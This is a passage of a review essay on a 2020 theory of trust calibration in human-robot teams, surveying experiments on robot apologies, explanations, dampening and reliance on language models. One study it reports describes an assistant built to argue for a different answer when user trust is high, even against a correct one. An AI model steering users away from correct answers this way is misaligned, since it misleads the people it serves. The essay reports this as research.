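| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The results were similar for human and robot partners. The choice explanation did not repair trust in the partner's benevolence, which fell further, but it may have made that trust better calibrated. Students had learned that their partner would risk their safety to save time, so they had good reason to think it less benevolent. This fits Propositions 9 and 10.

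The increase in perceived ability after the error explanation is harder to justify. Students learned that the sensor was too weak, and nobody had improved it, yet they rated the partner as more able. Kox and colleagues report that some students blamed the sensor and not the partner, even when the sensor was part of the robot. Some of the increase may also have come from a few minutes passing without another accident, which can't be ruled out because every group heard an explanation.

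### Believing in a robot and relying on it

In the Delft master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) measured beliefs separately from willingness to rely. Neerincx was on the thesis committee. Forty people aged 18 to 27 built figures from blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. Half worked with a person and half with a humanoid robot named Navel.

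In the second of three rounds, the teammate's instructions contained a deliberate mistake, which the teammate admitted afterwards. Before the third round, the teammate apologised, explained the mistake and promised to be more careful, then gave correct instructions. The average ratings after each round were:

| Teammate | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2, mistake | Round 3, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
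| Human | Benevolence | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Human | Competence | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Human | Willingness to rely | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Robot | Benevolence | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Robot | Competence | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Robot | Willingness to rely | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Guo found no reliable difference in perceived benevolence or competence between the human and the robot by the end. But people were still less willing to rely on the robot, by an estimated 0.75 points (95% credible interval 0.16 to 1.35). The robot's perceived benevolence increased most in the round with the mistake, perhaps because the robot admitted the mistake or because people were getting used to the robot.

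Guo reports very strong evidence that willingness to rely recovered less with the robot than with the human, but this compares only the points regained. In Guo's statistical model, willingness to rely on the human fell by 1.71 points and then rose by 1.33, while willingness to rely on the robot fell by 0.39 and then rose by 0.60. Willingness to rely on the robot therefore recovered fully, and it still ended lower than for the human because the gap between them had been even larger at the start.

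All participants received the apology and then a round without mistakes, so the study cannot separate the effect of the apology from that of good performance. The results also differed between competence and willingness to rely, so conclusions about trust can depend on which measure is used, and the 2020 theory does not prescribe one.

### Lowering expectations in advance

Kox also reports two studies that come close to testing dampening. Participants watched videos of two house searches, filmed from a searcher's point of view, in which a drone scouted ahead. The drone gave its certainty with each report in one house, for example that it was 70% certain an area was clear, but gave no figures in the other. In both houses it failed to warn of a danger on the second floor.

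Among 64 civilians, trust on the first floor was about the same with and without the figures. After the error, trust in the drone that had given the figures was 0.43 points higher on a six-point scale. Among 65 soldiers, trust was slightly higher overall with the figures, but they did not significantly reduce the drop in trust after the error.

The civilian result is consistent with the resilience in Proposition 8, but it doesn't show that lower expectations were the cause. Kox measured trust after the first report, when the drone gave 80%, and not again until after the error, so we don't know whether hearing 70% in between lowered anyone's expectations. The drone also gave a figure with every report, which is closer to general transparency than to a warning about an expected failure.

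The studies also don't show that the civilians became better calibrated. The drone made one correct report, one wrong report and one whose outcome the civilians never learned, which is far too few to check a claim of 70% accuracy. If the drone was right only half the time, the smaller drop in trust may have left them trusting it too much.

Kox cites an earlier study that is a closer match. People who heard in advance that a task was difficult for a robot judged the robot less harshly when it made a mistake. De Visser and colleagues give their own example, a robot whose automatically generated explanations they call a dampening strategy. But they report that the explanations improved trust, especially when the robot's abilities were low. If "improved" means that trust went up, this is the opposite of dampening as they define it.

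Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested whether a robot can prevent a violation by explaining unexpected behaviour as it happens. Eighty-two people followed a four-legged robot to a supply drop. On a training mission they crossed a river by a bridge, as planned. On the next mission the robot left the planned route, silently for half of the participants, while telling the others, who also received regular progress updates, that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up.

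Trust fell after the silent detour and stayed stable after the explained one, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The updates did not increase people's reported workload. These results support the idea in Propositions 9 and 10 that information can prevent undertrust when a robot does something sensible but surprising.

The study also shows how an explanation can maintain trust that the robot doesn't deserve. For half of the participants, the riverbed turned out to be quicksand and the mission failed. Until then, they had no way to tell that the robot's explanation was wrong. Trust ended 1.6 points lower after failure than after success. But trust in the robot that had explained itself still ended 0.8 points higher than trust in the silent one, and this advantage did not reliably depend on whether the robot's route had worked. Propositions 9 and 10 assume that the information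 is accurate, so they don't cover a robot that is sincerely mistaken.

### Minutes and months

The missions with explosives lasted about twelve minutes each, in 45-minute sessions, and the rounds in Guo's pilot took five to seven minutes. Sessions of about an hour are long enough to test whether one apology or warning changes the next trust rating, but too short to test whether an operator still accepts the twentieth apology, whether months of false alarms teach her to ignore warnings, or whether accumulated goodwill limits the loss of trust after an error.

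Proposition 6 is even further from a proper test. In the experiments by Kox and Guo, the researchers planned the robots' mistakes and scripted what the robots would say about them. The robots did not forecast their own trust violations, so the researchers could not compare hits with false alarms. A suitable study would run for several months with a robot that makes its own forecasts, and would record all four cases. Researchers would also regularly ask operators how well they think the robot performs and compare their answers with its actual performance.

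## How later work on teams and reliance on AI has used the theory

In June 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 358 citations of the 2020 article. This count is a weak measure of influence, since a citing work may build a new model on the article or mention it only in passing. Seven citing works from 2023 to 2026 use the article in four ways, and none reports an experiment designed to test any of its ten propositions.

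- **Definition of calibration.** Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites it for the difference between how much people trust a robot and how accurate that trust is. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, cite it for the view that both overtrust and undertrust cause problems and need managing over time.
- **Source of methods.** Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, refer readers to its list of ways to dampen trust.
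- **Basis for a new model.** De Visser, Momen and colleagues reuse the whole model, changing "human-robot team" to "human-AI team". Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, take mutual calibration from it as their goal.
- **Passing mention.** Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, list it among four references for the statement that trust changes over time, although Neerincx co-wrote both papers. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, cite it once, on confusion about what trust means.

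Beltrão and colleagues borrow the definition but may apply it loosely. They showed people short videos of facial recognition, then surveyed 711 of them about its use by police and 227 about paying by face scan. They suggest that moderate to high trust is healthy and that answering "I trust it completely" may indicate overtrust. In the 2020 theory, whether trust is too high depends on how well the system works, which the surveys did not measure.

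### One faulty drone among four

In the 2020 model, each teammate already formed a view of the other. De Visser, Momen and colleagues emphasise this more. They argue that researchers had mostly tried to make machines either easier for people to understand or better at reading people. In conversation, people do both at once and correct misunderstandings as they arise. De Visser and colleagues want humans and machines to keep adapting their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour to each other in the same way, but they don't explain how a machine would do it.

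Their most useful example is an experiment led by co-author James Walliser. Participants supervised four drones whose software identified targets in images, and they could open an image to check the software's answer. All four drones were always right for some participants, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Half the conditions included information about the drones' accuracy.

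Without this information, participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the faulty drone and the others. With it, they trusted the faulty drone much less and checked it more often, as they should. But they trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than informed participants whose drones were all perfect. The authors call this the system-wide trust effect. They report that combining the information with training on scenarios produced the best checking rates and response times.

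The 2020 model cannot represent this effect because it describes only two teammates and the goodwill between them. A version for larger teams would need a rule for how one robot's failure changes beliefs about another. Some spillover is sensible, since a fault in one drone is evidence about others that run the same software. But the participants here knew that only one drone was faulty, so the extra checks were unnecessary.

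### How far a machine should trust a person

Researchers at Delft and elsewhere use the term "artificial trust" for a machine's belief about how far it can trust a teammate with a particular task. Centeio Jorge and colleagues describe this belief as covering competence, whether the teammate can do the task, and willingness, whether the teammate will do it. Willingness can depend on the task itself, such as how much effort it takes or how far away it is. For example, a rescue robot might learn that its operator reads heat images quickly but keeps putting off the flooded rooms, and so search those rooms itself.

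This partly fills a gap in the 2020 model, which called for the robot to adopt a trust stance towards the operator but included almost no detail and no procedure for doing so. The Delft version adds a risk, because an operator who learns that the robot has assigned her a low level of trust may trust it less in return.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose an experiment but report no results. In a simulated search and rescue, one version of an artificial teammate would ignore people's preferences, a second would give them the tasks they liked most, and a third would also tell them the plan before the first mission. After that mission, everyone could change the task allocation.

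The paper acknowledges that there is no ground truth for a person's trustworthiness to check the machine's estimate against. It proposes judging the system by team performance, satisfaction and people's trust in it. These measures are practical, but they don't measure calibration. A machine that hands out pleasant tasks could score well on satisfaction while badly misjudging what people can do.

### Accurate trust and sufficient trust

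Webb and Hunt propose "active trust management", which aims for trust that is good enough for the task at hand. They call this satisficing. The "active trust calibration" of the 2020 article has a different aim.

Their procedure starts before the mission, when the team fills in a trust survey, learns how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail, and agrees when a person should take control. During the mission, the robot estimates trust from behaviour, such as how often people delegate tasks to it, override it or keep their distance, because pop-up questionnaires would be unwelcome in a real emergency. Each robot keeps one model of its trust in others and another of their trust in it.

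If trust is too low for the next task, the robot can try to raise it, or the team can reduce the robot's autonomy so that the task requires less trust. If the robot is poorly suited to the task, it can dampen trust. Afterwards the team reviews the logs and simulates what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Accurate trust and sufficient trust can come apart. In the following invented cases, the robot always finds seven people in ten:

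| Operator believes it finds | Task requires her to believe it finds | Calibrated? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | at least 8 | yes | no |
| 6 | at least 5 | no | yes |
| 9 | at least 8 | no | yes |

An operator may correctly rate a robot's trustworthiness at seven when a task requires eight. An apology or a reassuring message could raise her rating to eight, but that rating would be too high. Reducing the robot's autonomy is better. If she reviews its images herself, the task might require only six, and she can go ahead with an accurate belief. This approach adds to the 2020 theory, which concentrates on changing beliefs, although the theory's work agreements could restrict autonomy in the same way.

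Satisficing, or aiming only for sufficient trust, is safe only when the robot is at least as good as the task requires. The operator who believes "nine" trusts the robot enough, so a system that checked only for too little trust would not intervene, even though she would be relying on a robot that isn't good enough for the task. Webb and Hunt include dampening for such situations, but the robot must compare her trust with its own performance to determine when to use it.

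In an earlier study by their group, 22 people each searched a test area of about 200 square metres with two robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Movement might therefore give an early warning of falling trust, but the study did not use movement to control a robot or show whether a fall in trust was justified.

Webb and Hunt also consider teams that form in an emergency, in which people may never have encountered the robot. Members have to start with some trust in it, perhaps because they know the fire service that supplied it. The longitudinal theory is less helpful there because the people and the robot have no shared history.

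### Working side by side

In the experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, 80 people searched a simulated disaster area with a virtual agent called RescueBot. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20 that depended on the agent to different degrees. With complete independence, each partner could do everything alone. With complementary independence, the agent cleared obstacles and the person rescued victims. With optional interdependence, the partners could work alone or do the same job together four times faster. With required interdependence, they had to do everything together.

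Three times in the mission RescueBot forecast rain and recommended either taking shelter or carrying on. Its first and third recommendations were right. The second was wrong, and the agent explained the error and apologised. After each spell of rain, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5:

| Group | After first advice (right) | After second (wrong) | After third (right) | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
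|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

The agent's running accuracy was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. Trust followed these changes most closely in the two groups that worked jointly, and it ended significantly below its starting level only in those groups. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint work may make calibration more accurate. That would matter for the longitudinal theory because a team could improve calibration by changing how it divides its work, without the robot saying anything.

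The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Trust in the required group ended below its starting level, but its final score of 3.73 was still the highest of the four groups. The groups did not differ significantly at any single point. The correlation shows only that trust and accuracy rose and fell together. A score of 3.73 out of 5 can't be compared directly with 67% accuracy, so nobody can tell from these numbers which group trusted the agent too much.

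The study found no effect of interdependence on whether people followed good advice and ignored bad advice. Based on the published averages, 58 of the 80 participants followed the first recommendation, 60 followed the second, which was wrong, and 68 followed the third. So more people followed the agent after its mistake, although they said they trusted it less at that point.

The content of the advice probably explains this. The wrong advice was to carry on, and the next was to take shelter, which people who had just been caught in heavy rain might have done anyway. Guo's experiment also found that willingness to rely on a robot can differ from beliefs about it, and here actual behaviour moved in the opposite direction from the trust ratings.

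### A simulated robot that people trusted too much

Kalluri studied longer periods by simulating them. Five simulated people and five simulated robots worked for 2,000 steps of about a minute each, or some 33 hours, in five scenarios with 50 runs each. Trust ran from 0 to 100:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Trust at end | Change | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
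| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 50.8% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 63.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 50.9% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33.4% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57.0% |

The unreliable robots ended with the highest trust and the lowest success rate, which Kalluri presents as dangerous overtrust. But the final trust ranking mostly reflects the starting one. The simulation started the unreliable robots at a trust of 70, compared with 50 in the baseline and 20 in the recovery scenario, and they gained less trust than the robots in any other scenario.

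Surprisingly, trust rose when the robots were only 40% reliable. In this model, communication, like task success, can build trust. When Kalluri varied only the frequency of communication, it explained 20% of the variation in trust but only 1% of the variation in task success. The simulation shows how overtrust could persist under certain rules, but not that real people follow those rules. Kalluri compared eight of the simulation's correlations with a meta-analysis of experiments, and four fell within the expected ranges.

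Kalluri also credits de Visser and colleagues (2020) with finding that experts calibrate their trust faster than novices. The only 2020 work under de Visser's name in Kalluri's reference list is the theory article, which contains no data on people. The claim may be true, but it needs a different source.

### Why calibrated trust does not guarantee good decisions

Appropriate reliance means accepting each piece of advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people who use language-model agents as daily assistants, adds that it matters whether the AI or the person is better at the task. It quotes an earlier finding that trust calibration alone is "not sufficient" to improve decisions made with AI.

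Simple arithmetic shows why. An AI gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Its user knows this, so her trust is perfectly calibrated. She accepts 80 pieces of advice, but picks them at random. On average, the result is:

| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 64 | 16 |
| Advice is wrong | 16 | 4 |

She wrongly accepts 16 and wrongly rejects 16, so 32% of her decisions are wrong when she matches her acceptance rate to the AI's accuracy. Only 20% would be wrong if she accepted everything.

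To do better than 20%, she has to know something about individual answers. If the AI marks 25 answers as uncertain, and 15 of those are wrong, she can reject the 25 and accept the rest. She then wrongly rejects 10 and wrongly accepts 5, so her mistakes fall to 15%. The confidence measures in the 2020 article could supply this information. But she would be on the diagonal of the article's graph of perceived against actual trustworthiness in all three cases.

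Of the seven citing works, only the paper by de Visser, Momen and colleagues covers people's reliance on a language model. It reports only whether people in its experiment with moral questions intended to rely on the model. Studies of actual reliance also bear on the theory, because they show when people manage to calibrate their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with language models that were sometimes helpful and sometimes argued for false answers. Participants adjusted their reliance to the model's reliability when they learned the truth afterwards, but showed no significant adjustment when they didn't.

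Even with feedback, after four rounds in a row in which the AI model's arguments had supported a false answer, reliance fell to roughly chance level only among people who had been very confident in their own answer beforehand. This fits the passive loop of the 2020 model, in which beliefs improve only when errors are discovered, and suggests that the loop can be slow.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an intervention close to active calibration. In one experiment, 60 people answered questions with the help of a language model. For half of them, the assistant adapted to their current level of trust, giving reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons for a different answer, if it had any, when trust was high. Unlike the robot in the 2020 theory, this assistant responded to trust alone, so it could argue against a correct answer.

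### Judging reliance by its costs

The case-by-case definition relies on hindsight. An operator who follows a robot that is right 99% of the time has hardly made a poor choice when the robot happens to be wrong. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, avoid this problem by asking which action has the lowest expected total cost given the evidence so far. They apply this test to language models deciding how much to rely on imperfect partners, which is close to the problem of artificial trust.

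Their benchmark has 324 scenarios with three decisions each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. A common mistake was paying for unnecessary checks. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner was not worth the price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One such test cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046.

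In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have worked out. This corrected some errors and introduced others. A decision-maker with an accurate belief about a partner must still judge what a check would require, how bad an error would be and whether the check's result could change the decision. The 2020 model has a step for weighing risk but no formula for it. A calculation based on these factors could supply one where a team can quantify what checks require and the harm errors cause.

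In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, which does not cite the 2020 article, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply trust calibration to decisions it doesn't suit. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI which path to take. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The advice was accurate and the hiker's trust in it was justified, but neither fact settles whether the hiker should have taken the path at all, rather than waiting or turning back.

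They argue that calibration requires a fixed set of options, a stable standard, and a correct answer to compare the advice with. A rescue robot's report that a room is empty meets these conditions, since a crew can go in and look. A recommendation on whether to risk a crew to search an unstable building does not meet them, because the right choice depends on how the commander weighs one group's lives against another's. Discussing the choice with an AI may also change what she wants, and therefore the standard for judging the AI's advice.

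Benk and Sokol don't reject calibration for well-defined problems, and the commander's decision includes some. She needs to know how often the robot misses people and how well it detects cracks in a wall. Calibrated trust helps her with these problems, but she could judge them all correctly and still not know whether to send the crew in.
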